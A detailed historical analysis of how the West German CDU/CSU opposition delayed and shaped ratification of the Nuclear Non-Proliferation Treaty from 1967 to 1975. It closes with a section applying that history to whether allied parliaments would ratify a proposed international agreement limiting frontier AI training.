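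The opposition members asked the government to protect German firms from unfair competition, to secure them a share of any civil technology that the nuclear powers gained from developing explosives, and to speed up uranium enrichment with Britain and the Netherlands. They also wanted enrichment plants on German soil, and the government assured them that there was no legal or political obstacle to this. These requests concerned what the government would do after ratification, so it could meet them without reopening the treaty.

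### Carstens and his group

Carstens had been a state secretary in the Foreign Office until 1966 and had taken part in the early talks about the treaty. He entered the Bundestag only in 1972 and became chairman of the CDU/CSU parliamentary group in May 1973, after Rainer Barzel resigned because the group would not follow him in supporting West German membership of the United Nations. Less than a year later, Carstens faced a similar quarrel in the group over the treaty.

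The CDU/CSU parliamentary group debated the treaty on 12 February 1974. Richard Jaeger of the CSU, a vice-president of the Bundestag, described a discussion, presumably this one, in which Carstens, the group's chairman, gave his opinion only at the end, after four hours. According to Pawelczyk, who quoted him in the final debate, Jaeger had asked why a chairman who had the group behind him in a hundred votes should not be in the minority for once. Jaeger meant to defend Carstens, but in doing so he conceded that Carstens had lost the argument. Pawelczyk called Carstens's long silence on such an important question a political failure.

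The dispute divided the CDU itself. Gerhard Schröder, the former defence minister, and Richard von Weizsäcker, a future federal president, sided with Carstens, while Alfred Dregger, the leader of the CDU in Hesse, and Manfred Wörner, one of the party's defence specialists, sided with Strauss.

Birrenbach said the two camps differed mainly over how seriously to take the danger that Moscow would one day misread the treaty. He said those who meant to vote yes also understood the demand for a Soviet concession in return, but did not think it justified rejecting the treaty.

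#### The promised declaration on Europe

The government offered the doubters one concession, a declaration on the European option that it would hand over when it deposited its instrument of ratification. Birrenbach told the Bundestag that he and many of his friends in the group saw this as an important advance, though certainly not all of them did.

*Inkrafttreten des NV-Vertrages und des Verifikationsabkommens* (Roth, 1974), a Foreign Office memorandum written that May by the ambassador responsible for disarmament, gives the planned wording in its notes. Bonn would declare that no provision of the treaty could be read as hindering European unification, in particular the creation of a European Union with "entsprechenden Kompetenzen" (appropriate powers). The wording does not mention nuclear weapons, but readers who knew the dispute would understand which powers the government meant. In March,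 officials in Washington told the German embassy they were very satisfied that Bonn shared the sixth American interpretation. However, a government that wanted to deny the European option could read the same words as a general statement about European unity.

Wörner had noticed this weakness and had asked in the defence committee for a declaration that spelled out the nuclear side of the option. The SPD refused. In the final debate, Pawelczyk said that an explicit text would provoke objections from friendly governments, since Britain and France had made their views on sharing nuclear weapons clear and neutral Ireland now belonged to the European Community. He also believed that the demand was really meant to rescue the CDU/CSU from its deadlock, with half the group for the treaty and half against, and he did not think that was worth a quarrel in Europe. Mertes called this an insinuation.

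Both of Pawelczyk's reasons may have been sound. Wörner's text would have been more useful to a future German government than the vague one, but only if France and Britain had said nothing about it. A public denial by either would have left the European option weaker than before. The coalition also did not need to win opposition votes, so it could offer a sentence that satisfied the half of the group already inclined to agree.

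The declaration could not resolve Mertes's main objection either. It was unilateral, and he pointed out that nobody knew how the Soviet Union would respond. He was also more worried about the intermediate steps towards a European Union than about the finished union, and the planned sentence left open how much nuclear cooperation those steps could include.

#### Oil and uranium

The energy crisis gave the treaty's supporters a more practical argument. Arab oil producers had cut deliveries and raised prices in the autumn of 1973, and Birrenbach reminded the Bundestag that West Germany had little energy of its own apart from coal. Nuclear power seemed to be the solution, but it still depended on American uranium. The two enrichment plants that West Germany was planning with Britain and the Netherlands, at Capenhurst and Almelo, would start small and reach their planned capacity only in 1985.

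Wolfgang Mischnick, who led the FDP in the Bundestag, warned that no signatory would supply uranium to West Germany's power stations if the country stayed out of the treaty. Richard Stücklen, who led the CSU's deputies, called out that this was untrue. Stücklen was right about the law, because the treaty allowed exports to countries outside it that accepted inspections.

Yet the supporters had good reason to worry about fuel. Roth wrote that, given the American attitude, nobody could guarantee deliveries indefinitely on the basis of Euratom's own inspections. The verification agreement was meant to solve this problem, and the whole committee supported it. The fuel argument therefore supported the NPT only if the agreement could not take effect without the treaty, as the government and the committee's majority believed.

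### The debate of 20 February

The final debate began shortly after nine on a Wednesday morning, while the cabinet was holding its regular meeting. Opposition members complained that only three state secretaries had come to represent the government. Carstens said that at least the foreign minister should have been there.

After Mertes and Bangemann had reported from the committee, speakers from the coalition spent much of their time criticizing the opposition. Pawelczyk told Carstens that he had suffered a defeat both in his group and among his committee colleagues. Mischnick called the vote the third act of a tragedy: most of the group had abstained in 1972 on Brandt's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, it had split in 1973 over the United Nations, and now it was splitting again. He concluded that an opposition that could not agree on such questions was unfit to govern. Carl-Ludwig Wagner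 of the CDU asked in return what one should think of a chancellor whose own group chairman did not support him. He was alluding to Herbert Wehner, the SPD's leader in the Bundestag, who had disparaged Brandt during a visit to the Soviet Union a few months earlier.

#### Seidl's article and Strauss's intentions

The sharpest exchange concerned an article by Alfred Seidl in the *Bayernkurier*, the CSU newspaper that Strauss published. Seidl led the CSU in the Bavarian parliament and had defended Rudolf Hess at Nuremberg. He wrote that if a European nuclear force did not come about within a reasonable time, every German government would have to consider equipping the Bundeswehr with nuclear weapons. He also urged the Bundestag and Bundesrat to reject the treaty.

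Seidl, a prominent opponent of the treaty, was openly calling for what the group denied wanting. Pawelczyk challenged Strauss and Carstens to disown him and complained that Strauss's letter to the group had not been clear enough on the point. Stücklen replied that Strauss had never demanded or sought national control over nuclear weapons, that Strauss fully approved of this statement, and that Seidl had written on his own responsibility. When Pawelczyk asked for a plain statement that Seidl did not speak for the CSU, members of the opposition called out their agreement. Strauss does not appear on the list of speakers that day, but according to Hans-Jürgen Wischnewski of the SPD, he had said that the question of German nuclear weapons did not arise.

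Stücklen's denial was defensible as an account of policy, since Strauss had consistently asked for a shared force. But by saying "at no time", Stücklen claimed more than anyone could know, and his claim fits badly with Strauss's later regret, in his memoirs, over the promise of 1954. Seidl's article had also supplied an example of the suspicion that Bangemann said a refusal would arouse abroad. Mertes protested that the coalition was turning Seidl into a bogeyman. He had a point, because nobody had shown that any of the members voting that day shared Seidl's view.

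Mischnick also quoted Strauss's phrase about a Versailles of cosmic dimensions, called it a monstrous claim dripping with national resentment, and complained that Strauss had never withdrawn it. Mischnick said Strauss had used it after leaving the government, which would date it to late 1969 or later. The Bundestag's record shows no one on the CSU benches disputing the quotation, although Stücklen and others often interrupted the speech.

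#### Four conditions from 1967

Mischnick's best material was a press statement of 7 February 1967 in which Stücklen had named four conditions for recommending that West Germany sign the treaty. First, the treaty must not impair civil nuclear energy in the slightest or expose industry to Soviet inspectors. Second, West Germany must have a say over the use of nuclear weapons from its soil. Third, a European federal government must be able to defend itself with nuclear weapons. Fourth, an adequate American security guarantee must continue.

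Mischnick argued that all four conditions were now fulfilled. Stücklen, the leader of the CSU's deputies, called back "Punkt 1, ja!" (point one, yes), but added that the four had not been his only conditions. He was giving up the objection that the treaty endangered industry, which had been one of the loudest in 1967. The verification agreement had changed his position. He conceded nothing on the other three conditions. The second was the weakest part of Mischnick's case, since West Germany discussed nuclear strategy with its allies but had no veto over the firing of American warheads.

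#### Carstens speaks for both sides

Carstens said he was speaking for all members of his group, both those voting for the treaty and those voting against it. The Social Democrats laughed. Carstens told Wischnewski that hearing the statement might make him worry less about Carstens's future as chairman.

Carstens began by saying that all members of the CDU/CSU group stood by the renunciation of 1954, wanted no national control of nuclear weapons and favoured disarmament under inspection. He recalled that the SPD had voted against the treaty that contained the renunciation. All members of his group, he said, also had serious doubts about the NPT. He called it the classic example of an unequal treaty and said the coalition's speakers would have impressed him more if they had admitted that it had faults.

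Carstens then repeated a remark he had heard Dean Rusk make years before, that the Soviet Union's only aim in the whole negotiation was to get a German signature. He did not think this was reason enough to refuse, but he objected that West Germany was binding itself to Moscow and receiving nothing, and he saw Brandt's signature in 1969 as the start of a series of treaties with the East that followed this pattern. Since then, he said, the Soviet Union had built up its nuclear forces and navy. He added that the Atlantic alliance was in a poor state, partly because the government had protested to Washington during the Middle East war of the previous October.

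Much of this speech could have come from Mertes. Pawelczyk interrupted to point out that Carstens was going to vote yes, and Carstens told him to wait. The approach made sense for Carstens, whose predecessor as chairman had lost the post over a similar vote. He could not change the result, and he might have lost the leadership if he had tried to impose his own view. By listing objections that everyone in the group shared, he could present the split as a disagreement about what conclusion to draw from them.

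The coalition had little interest in helping him hide the split. Wischnewski requested separate roll-call votes on the treaty and the verification agreement. He explained that it was illogical to vote for the agreement but against the treaty on which it rested. A member of the opposition asked whether the Italians were illogical too, since Italy meant to ratify the agreement first. Whatever Wischnewski's motive, the separate votes recorded the name of every member who voted inconsistently.

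### The roll call

The treaty passed by 355 votes to 90, with no abstentions. All 90 votes against it came from the CDU/CSU, but more of the group's members voted for it than against it. Deputies from West Berlin voted separately because the Allied powers did not allow them a full vote.

| | Full votes held | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 230 | 209 | 0 |
| FDP | 41 | 35 | 0 |
| CDU/CSU | 225 | 111 | 90 |
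| Total | 496 | 355 | 90 |
| West Berlin deputies | – | 15 | 7 |

The coalition did not need the 111 CDU/CSU votes in favor. If every CDU/CSU member who took part had voted no, the coalition would still have carried the bill by 244 votes to 201. But the CDU/CSU support raised the yes vote to more than two-thirds of the chamber, which made it much less likely that a later CDU-led government would try to leave the treaty.

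The group's majority for the treaty is surprising because Carstens had been in the minority at the earlier meeting. Only hours before the vote, Wischnewski said that most of the group had not followed its chairman, probably referring to that meeting. Some members may have changed their minds in the week after the meeting, or some opponents may have stayed away from the vote. Attendance may also have differed between the two occasions.

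Even without a count by party, the totals make it very likely that most CDU/CSU members who voted supported the treaty. If all 271 coalition members with full votes had voted yes, only 84 yes votes would have come from the CDU/CSU, fewer than the 90 noes. But 51 members with full votes did not take part, and if at least seven of them belonged to the coalition, the CDU/CSU's yes votes outnumbered the noes. It would be odd if almost all of the absentees had belonged to the opposition.

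The dispute deeply divided the CDU. The CSU had 48 full votes, so even if all of them went against the treaty, at least 42 of the noes must have come from the CDU. Strauss had led the resistance for nine years, but in 1974 it was no longer mainly Bavarian.

Most of Berlin's Christian Democrats seem to have voted against the treaty, while most of the CDU/CSU group voted for it. The city sent twelve Social Democrats, nine Christian Democrats and one Free Democrat. If all thirteen coalition members voted yes, only two of the Christian Democrats did, and seven voted no. Mertes had argued that the conflict with Moscow could flare up again over Berlin at any time, and this argument may have carried more weight with members from the city.

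A few minutes after the vote on the treaty, the Bundestag approved the verification agreement by 444 votes to 0. The treaty's opponents had said all along that they would support the agreement, and almost all of them voted for it, accepting the inspections that the NPT required.

### Could the opponents afford to vote no?

Critics accused the treaty's opponents of rejecting it only because they knew it would pass. In his report, Mertes called the charge an insinuation. He said that if his side had been the majority, it would have ratified the verification agreement and suspended work on the NPT.

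His statement deserves some credit, because the treaty's opponents had put more effort into fighting it than a mere gesture required. Strauss had fought it in 1967 and 1968, when he had a real chance of stopping it and might have broken up a government in the attempt. Mertes had worked against it as an official, before he had a vote. The minority on the committee had set out its alternative in writing and defended it in detail.

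The alternative was much weaker than Mertes suggested. It depended on bringing the verification agreement into force while West Germany stayed outside the NPT. But the agreement could take effect only when all seven non-nuclear members of Euratom had completed their procedures, and Roth reported in May that several of them thought every partner had to join the NPT first. His own ministry leaned towards the same view. Even if a Bundestag led by Mertes's camp had approved the agreement, West Germany's partners might not have put it into effect, and the country would have gone on relying on American patience for its uranium.

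The opponents did not have to solve this problem, because the coalition solved it for them. They could vote for the agreement that would keep the fuel coming and against the treaty, knowing that others would approve it. Even if they meant their opposition sincerely, it did not put the fuel supply at risk, and their own policy was not going to be tested.

Mertes said in closing that nobody could know how Moscow would use the treaty, so it was good that a minority in the Bundestag opposed its risks with good arguments. He may have hoped that a strong vote against the treaty would warn the Soviet Union not to stretch its meaning. But Bangemann and Wischnewski feared that Germans who kept insisting that the text could support a Soviet interpretation were making that interpretation more respectable. The foreign affairs committee, including its minority, had agreed that unnecessary discussion of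 such difficulties could weaken West Germany's own case.

The charge also does not explain the yes votes. If the result was certain, the 111 members who supported the treaty could have voted no and avoided a public split. Some of them disliked it nearly as much as the opponents did, and Birrenbach spoke of grave doubts. According to Bangemann, some opposition members on the committee came to support the treaty partly because other European Community states had already ratified it. Mischnick appealed to their loyalty to the alliance, arguing that politicians who constantly accused the government of neglecting Washington could hardly reject a treaty that Washington wanted. Before Mischnick spoke, Mertes had said that members of the Nixon administration had shown understanding and respect for the minority's concerns. This was plausible, since Nixon had never pressed Bonn hard, but it did not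 mean that Washington would have welcomed a refusal.

### Bavaria's last attempt

The bill still had to go back to the Bundesrat, where Seidl had also called for its rejection. On 8 March 1974 the Bavarian government asked the chamber to send the bill to the mediation committee, where members of the Bundestag and Bundesrat look for a compromise on disputed laws.

A compromise was hardly possible, because neither chamber could alter the treaty. But under the Basic Law, the Bundesrat may object to a law of this kind only after the mediation committee has dealt with it, so Bavaria had to win the vote on its motion before the states could lodge an objection. The coalition's 271 members could then have overridden the objection. At most, Bavaria could have gained a delay and another public debate.

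The five states led by the CDU or CSU held 21 of the 41 votes in the Bundesrat, including Bavaria's five. That was just enough to pass the motion if all five states had voted for it. According to the notes to Roth's memorandum, the Bundesrat rejected the motion and approved both the treaty and the verification agreement, so at least one CDU-led government must have withheld its support.

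## What did the opposition delay or change?

West Germany deposited its ratification of the NPT 82 months after the treaty opened for signature. CDU/CSU resistance accounts for about a year of that, nearly all of it before Bonn signed. The critics had more effect on the treaty's terms and on what Bonn declared when it joined than on the timing, although diplomats, scientists and other governments also influenced both.

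| Interval | Length | Effect of CDU/CSU resistance | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening (July 1968) to signature (November 1969) | 17 months | Large, about a year | Invasion of Czechoslovakia, election campaign, little American pressure |
| Signature to bill in the Bundestag (September 1973) | 45 months | Slight | Unfinished verification agreement, treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, shrinking majority |
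| Bill to vote (February 1974) | 5 months | None beyond ordinary debate | Committee work |
| Vote to deposit (May 1975) | 14 months | None | Euratom partners, above all Italy |

### Seventeen months to the signature

Brandt had wanted the Grand Coalition to sign the treaty by early autumn 1968, about fourteen months before West Germany did. Any government would have lost some of that time. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, few chancellors would have hurried to sign a treaty that Moscow wanted so badly, and from January 1969 the Nixon administration did not press Bonn to sign.

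By the summer of 1969, the remaining obstacle was mostly political. On 13 August Kiesinger's cabinet went through the points that the ministries still wanted to clarify and told the Foreign Office to take them up with Washington. Those talks ran from 29 to 31 October, starting a week after Brandt became chancellor. The new foreign minister, Walter Scheel of the FDP, told parliament that the result was good (Deutscher Bundestag, *10. Sitzung*, 1969). Officials had no doubt prepared for the talks, but questions that took three days to settle can hardly have been what kept Kiesinger from signing. The election campaign explains why nobody settled them in September, but not why the cabinet was still discussing them in August, thirteen months after the treaty opened for signature.

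The new government also obtained assurances from Moscow. In April the Soviet ambassador had already distanced himself from Soviet press reports that the treaty ruled out West German participation in the gas centrifuge project for enriching uranium. At a meeting that autumn, a state secretary handed him a draft statement on the questions Brandt had raised, including equal treatment in civil nuclear energy, according to an interpreter's record (Buring 1969). On 6 November the Soviet government repeated in writing that the IAEA's budget should pay for inspections. It also confirmed that the Security Council's resolution on help against nuclear attack covered West Germany, which did not yet belong to the United Nations.

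Other countries' signing dates give a rough measure of the delay. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed in August 1968, and Italy signed ten months before West Germany. Switzerland and Japan signed at about the same time as West Germany. Without the CSU's threat, the West German government might therefore have signed around the same time as Italy.

### The debate of 12 November 1969

The CDU/CSU made the treaty its first business in opposition. Its formal question to the government about the treaty was printed paper number one of the new Bundestag. The government answered in writing on 7 November, and the chamber debated it on Wednesday 12 November. The Wilson Center's introduction dates the debate to 8 November, a Saturday, but the stenographic record clearly shows that it took place on the 12th.

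Gerhard Stoltenberg of the CDU, who had been minister for scientific research until October, spoke first for the CDU/CSU group and said it was not pleading for a definitive German no. Herbert Wehner, the SPD's leader in the Bundestag, called out that he could only laugh. Stoltenberg replied that Wehner had taken the group's views more seriously in cabinet over the previous three years. Both men had sat in Kiesinger's cabinet, where the CDU/CSU's objections had been enough to prevent a decision, but in opposition it could only ask the government to wait.

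Stoltenberg wanted Bonn to settle the inspection arrangements before it signed. He demanded exact guarantees against double inspections by Euratom and the IAEA, a strict limit on what the IAEA could check, and a rule on who would pay. He saw no hurry, because China, India, Japan, Brazil, Israel and several other important states had not signed either. Above all, he thought West Germany would get satisfactory terms only if it kept its decision open until the negotiations ended and made clear to other governments that it would join if it got those terms.

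Scheel answered that Euratom could not begin negotiating with the IAEA until its members had signed. He said the government would protect West German interests by declaring at signature that it would not ratify without a satisfactory agreement. He added that he could not understand why parliament, which had the right to approve treaties, cared so much more about the government's right to sign them than about ratification.

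The outcome on inspections supported Scheel. Bonn had signed the treaty more than three years before the 1973 inspection agreement, but withholding ratification gave it enough leverage to get terms that satisfied the whole foreign affairs committee, including the treaty's opponents. Refusing to sign would in theory have given Bonn more leverage over the meaning of "control", but the text had been final since July 1968, and Washington had already refused in 1967 to put a definition in writing.

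Strauss did not speak in this debate either. Three days later he attacked the treaty in the *Bayernkurier*, again drawing on Schnippenkötter's memorandum. The Bundestag's foreign affairs and defence committees met jointly and confidentially on 27 November, and the government signed the treaty the next day.

### Almost four years without a bill

Bonn had promised not to ratify the treaty before the verification agreement existed, which was not until April 1973. The government's own terms therefore ruled out ratification for the first 40 months after it signed. The bill reached the Bundestag only five months later.

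Most of the 40 months passed before the negotiators met. The IAEA's board approved the general rules for such agreements only in April 1971, and Euratom's talks with the agency began that November. Euratom itself had been slow to agree on a position. Stoltenberg complained in 1969 that even governments which publicly urged Bonn to join showed little interest in working out the details. France's rejection of the whole treaty made a common position even harder to reach.

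The coalition's domestic weakness is unlikely to explain the delay, because no NPT bill was due until the inspectors' agreement was ready, and by then the election of November 1972 had restored the majority. Before the election, defections had worn away the small majority with which the SPD and FDP began. On 27 April 1972 the CDU/CSU came within two votes of replacing Brandt with Rainer Barzel, and the next day the Bundestag split 247 to 247 on the chancellor's budget. Introducing another disputed treaty then would have been reckless, especially as the government was already using its limited political strength on the treaties with Moscow and Warsaw.

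The CDU/CSU might still have slowed ratification indirectly by making Bonn demand more from the IAEA than it otherwise would have. This effect was probably small, because the SPD and the nuclear industry wanted nearly the same terms, and the negotiations with the agency took less than a year once they had started. Signing a year earlier would not have helped much either, since the agency's general rules were not ready.

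### Fourteen months after the vote

Once both chambers had approved the treaty, no domestic obstacle to depositing the instrument of ratification remained. Roth explained in a memorandum of May 1974 that Bonn still had to wait because the verification agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the deposit, which made West Germany dependent on the slowest of its Euratom partners.

Denmark and Ireland already belonged to the NPT and needed only a government regulation to bring the verification agreement into force, although Denmark planned to wait for the others. The Benelux parliaments hoped to finish in the summer, but Belgium had just gone through a long government crisis. Italy was furthest behind. Its government was taking the verification agreement first, so Roth did not expect Italy to approve the NPT before the end of the year. The European Community also had to adapt Euratom's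 inspection rules, and the Commission had not yet drafted the changes.

Bonn also had its own deadline, because only parties to the treaty could take part in the first review conference, which would open in Geneva in May 1975. Another official had warned in March 1974 that the conference might propose new limits on civil nuclear energy. Washington was already suggesting that exporters should attach inspections to technical knowledge as well as to material and equipment, which could have affected West Germany's planned enrichment plants. Concern for the country's nuclear industry gave the government a reason to join quickly. West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux states all deposited their ratifications on 2 May 1975, three days before the conference began. The verification agreement did not take effect until February 1977, later than Roth's timetable allowed.

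A dispute with Moscow over West Berlin affected where Bonn deposited its instruments of ratification. In April 1974 the Soviet government protested against the article extending West Germany's ratification law to West Berlin, calling it a breach of the four-power agreement on the city. Roth thought that Bonn could not deposit in Moscow without making its statement on Berlin there, and that the Soviets would almost certainly refuse to accept it. The treaty record in *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975*, published by IALANA, an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear weapons, lists deposits only in Washington and London.

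### Italy and Japan

| State | Signature | Deposit | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | August 1968 | 2 May 1975 | 80 |
| Italy | January 1969 | 2 May 1975 | 75 |
| West Germany | November 1969 | 2 May 1975 | 65 |
| Japan | February 1970 | June 1976 | 76 |

West Germany took less time between signing the treaty and depositing its ratification than any of the other three countries. The Dutch and Italians also waited, because the same inspection agreement bound all four, which suggests that the CDU/CSU was not the main cause of late ratification.

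Italy is a limited comparison because it also belonged to Euratom, so a delay in Bonn could hold up Rome as easily as a delay in Rome could hold up Bonn. Japan is a more independent comparison. It had no Euratom partners to wait for, and the Liberal Democratic Party governed alone, without a coalition partner like the CSU. Scheel told the Bundestag in November 1969 that Japan was preparing to sign, based on what the Japanese science minister had told his German counterpart the day before. Japan signed within three months but then took more than six years to ratify. The right wing of the ruling party disliked the treaty for much the same reasons as the CSU, and the government wanted inspection terms as good as Euratom's.

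Japan's delay suggests that having an advanced nuclear industry but no bomb was enough reason for a country to move slowly. It also suggests that a divided governing party can hold up a treaty even when no coalition partner threatens to leave. If the CDU/CSU had stayed in office after 1969, West Germany might well have delayed as Japan did, and either joined after its Euratom partners or delayed their joining too.

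### Who changed the text?

In 1969 both the CDU/CSU and the SPD claimed credit for the improvements to the treaty. Stoltenberg said that the critical debate the CDU/CSU began in the winter of 1966–67 had gradually led others to understand the objections and press them more energetically. The SPD's Gerhard Flämig credited Brandt and his ambassadors, and said that no other non-nuclear country had obtained so much. One of the ambassadors he named, Schnippenkötter, had drafted many of the requests but had hoped to keep West Germany out of the treaty.

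Bonn's clearest gains were in the inspection article. According to Malin, most of the American changes after December 1966 responded directly to German requests. An early version put all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities under the IAEA. The revised draft attached to his paper covered only nuclear material and allowed another inspection system, such as Euratom's, if the agency could verify it. Under a draft of early April 1967, the IAEA's own inspections would still apply automatically if the two organisations had not agreed within three years. Bonn proposed a different paragraph on 19 April, and the United States accepted it at a NATO meeting the next day. The new wording kept the deadline but dropped the automatic takeover, which would have let the agency replace Euratom's inspectors by waiting out the three years.

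These ideas came from officials and engineers. A new passage in the preamble supported inspection by instruments at "strategic points", which would reduce the need for inspectors to walk through whole plants. The nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe did much of the work on this method. The timing gives Stoltenberg's claim some support, although the CDU/CSU did not invent such proposals. Washington rewrote the article in March and April 1967, just after Adenauer and Strauss had turned the treaty into a national controversy. American officials knew that Kiesinger faced determined opponents in his own party.

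The time limit is a clearer concession to the CDU, because Kiesinger reportedly needed one to win over his party. The American draft of April 1967 still had no time limit, while the final text set an initial term of 25 years. Italy, which unlike West Germany had a seat at the Geneva negotiations, also pressed for a limit, so West Germany was not solely responsible for the concession. The parties largely undid it in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely.

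The sixth American interpretation, on a European federation, addressed a concern that the CDU and CSU felt more strongly than the SPD. It preserved the distant possibility of a nuclear-armed federation but excluded the joint nuclear force that Strauss wanted as a step towards union. The critics did not get a written definition of control or anything else they requested that would have reopened the bargain between Washington and Moscow.

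### What Bonn declared in 1969 and 1975

When West Germany signed the treaty, it issued a statement of nineteen points and a longer diplomatic note. Points 11 to 19 deal with civil nuclear energy, Euratom or inspections. In them, the government promised not to ratify before there was a satisfactory verification agreement and asked for a fair division of the costs. The note quotes an American assurance that the treaty would not affect research on nuclear fusion. Stoltenberg had just said that German scientists were worried about this. Industry, the research centres and the Euratom Commission had been raising most of these subjects for years. Stoltenberg had demanded that they be settled before signature, and the government made settling them a condition for ratification.

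The passage on NATO owes more to the parliamentary opposition. In its question, the CDU/CSU had asked what would happen if NATO dissolved while the NPT stayed in force. Scheel replied that Bonn would declare the continued existence of NATO, or an equivalent security system, a precondition of its accession. The note is weaker, saying that the government "understands" that NATO or such a system will continue to ensure the country's security. But the statement adds that West Germany remains free to protect its supreme interests by measures of self-defence under the UN Charter.

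Neither document defines control over nuclear weapons. On Europe, the government says in the statement only that it signs "convinced" that the treaty will not hamper unification, which binds nobody. The 1975 declaration is firmer because it contains the sentence on European unification that the government had offered to the doubters in the CDU/CSU before the 1974 vote. That sentence is the clearest example of wording that domestic critics obtained in a declaration.

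Foreign governments limited what West Germany could say in its ratification statement. When a German diplomat showed the draft to the British Foreign Office in March 1974, an official there warned him about the English word "conditions" in the first sentence. The official said that Britain, as a depositary of the treaty, might be unable to accept a conditional ratification, and that the Soviet Union might exploit the point. The final version sets out "the understanding on which" Bonn becomes a party.

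The 1975 declaration has only six points and no longer mentions the costs of inspection, the security resolution or the refusal to recognise East Germany. By then the verification agreement had dealt with inspections, and both German states had joined the United Nations. No other government had to accept the six points, so they mainly show how Bonn wanted others to read the treaty.

### The Eastern treaties and Helsinki

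In the spring of 1972 the CDU/CSU could have blocked Brandt's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in the Bundestag, a power it never had over the NPT. The American magazine Time reported during the debate that the opposition had said for almost two years it would never vote for the treaties, but did not want to be blamed for defeating them. On 17 May the Moscow treaty passed by 248 votes to 10, with 238 abstentions. If everyone who abstained had voted no, the treaty would have failed on a tie.

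In return for letting the treaties through, the group obtained a joint Bundestag resolution stating that they did not anticipate a peace settlement for Germany and created no legal basis for the existing frontiers. The government handed the resolution to the Soviet ambassador. As with the NPT declarations, the critics left the treaty text unchanged but gained a German statement about its meaning.

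The opposition had even less leverage over the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states set out principles for security and cooperation in Europe. On 25 July, two days after the cabinet approved the text, the CDU/CSU asked the Bundestag to call on the government not to sign. As the foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, explained in the debate, the Final Act was not a treaty under international law, so it needed no consent law and the Bundestag could only express an opinion (Deutscher Bundestag, *183. Sitzung*, 1975). The coalition defeated the motion, and Helmut Schmidt, who had succeeded Brandt as chancellor, signed a week later.

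This time Strauss spoke, as did Carstens, Mertes and Schröder, who had taken different sides on the NPT the year before. The group risked little by formally calling for refusal when it knew it would lose. In 1972, when voting no could have blocked the treaties, most of its members had abstained. The CSU's conduct in the Grand Coalition, when it had a real chance of stopping the NPT, does not fit this pattern.

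### Blocking and raising the price

Tsebelis's veto player theory accounts well for the sudden change in October 1969. Until then the CSU held something close to a partisan veto, because Kiesinger needed the support of the joint CDU/CSU parliamentary group. The change of government removed that veto without changing anybody's opinion of the treaty, and West Germany signed within weeks. In the spring of 1972 a united opposition could have blocked any bill, but the Bundestag was not considering the NPT at the time.

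Tsebelis's theory fits less well after the 1974 vote, because he designed it for decisions inside a political system, and by then West Germany needed the agreement of other parliaments. The Italian parliament had more influence over when West Germany joined the treaty than the ninety dissenting members of the Bundestag did.

Robert Putnam's article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) helps explain how an opposition can change an agreement it cannot stop. Putnam describes negotiation as a game on two levels, in which governments bargain with each other and each must then win approval at home. He calls the set of agreements that would win that approval a win-set. A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that parliament will not accept anything worse.

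By that logic, the undecided part of the CDU was more useful to German diplomats than Strauss was. Its members might have accepted a treaty with a time limit and better inspection rules, so Washington had a reason to offer those terms. Strauss would not have accepted any treaty, so his threats could prevent a signature but gave the Americans no reason to make concessions.

The effect of this argument is easier to establish than Bonn's use of it abroad. Washington knew about Kiesinger's difficulties, and Malin linked the proposed time limit directly to the chancellor's party. But he cited only "a recent report", which could have reflected a deliberate signal from the chancellery or ordinary embassy gossip. Stoltenberg openly recommended the method in 1969, when he asked the government to keep its decision in doubt until it got the terms it wanted. The Brandt government used a milder version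 by making ratification depend on the verification agreement. It could do this without invoking the CDU/CSU because its Euratom partners insisted on the same condition.

The argument also had a disadvantage for a country with West Germany's history that is not apparent from Putnam's model. Domestic resistance can win sympathy abroad if foreigners believe that the government wants the agreement. But speeches about keeping a nuclear option open made it easier for Moscow, and for some of Bonn's allies, to suspect that the government secretly wanted the same thing and was using its critics as cover.

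## Would allied parliaments obstruct an AI restraint agreement?

If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to limit the most capable AI systems, they would want other countries to join, and in most allied democracies parliament would have to approve. The history of the NPT suggests that opponents in those parliaments could make joining difficult. No AI restraint agreement exists to test this directly, but the published drafts, the current US–China talks and a 2023 dispute over European AI rules provide some evidence. It suggests that opponents could delay their own country's entry and demand more concessions in return, but probably could not stop an agreement that the two leading AI powers wanted.

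### What the drafts ask of allies

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects artificial superintelligence to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles, the first of which is modelled on Article I of the NPT, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The draft depends on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow because of the two powers' influence, with sanctions for those that need more pressure.

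The draft measures training runs by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a leading model of late 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into more efficient AI algorithms and better AI chips.

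An ally that joined the agreement would lose control as well as computing power. The United States and China form the initial Executive Council, and each has a veto. Amendments bind every member as soon as the council agrees on them, while other members can only make recommendations. A country may leave on twelve months' notice, but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. As a last resort, members may use military force against AI facilities anywhere.

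The draft has no article on signature, ratification or entry into force, although it requires members to register their chips within 120 days of entry into force. Scher and colleagues discuss national legislation, such as the penalties each member must introduce for banned research, only as something states do after joining. They offer the text as an illustration, and in an earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the drafters admitted that they were not well versed in international law. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that they think ratification would be easy. Still, the best-known plan does not address ratification, the problem that kept West Germany out of the NPT for years.

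Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO states and China have already signed a cap on training and asks when they should relax it. He recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development, and a right to withdraw on four months' notice. He argues that states are more likely to join if they know the commitment can end. Undecided members of the CDU wanted a time limit in the NPT for much the same reason, so Finke's version would probably be easier to get through a parliament than MIRI's, which has no end date.

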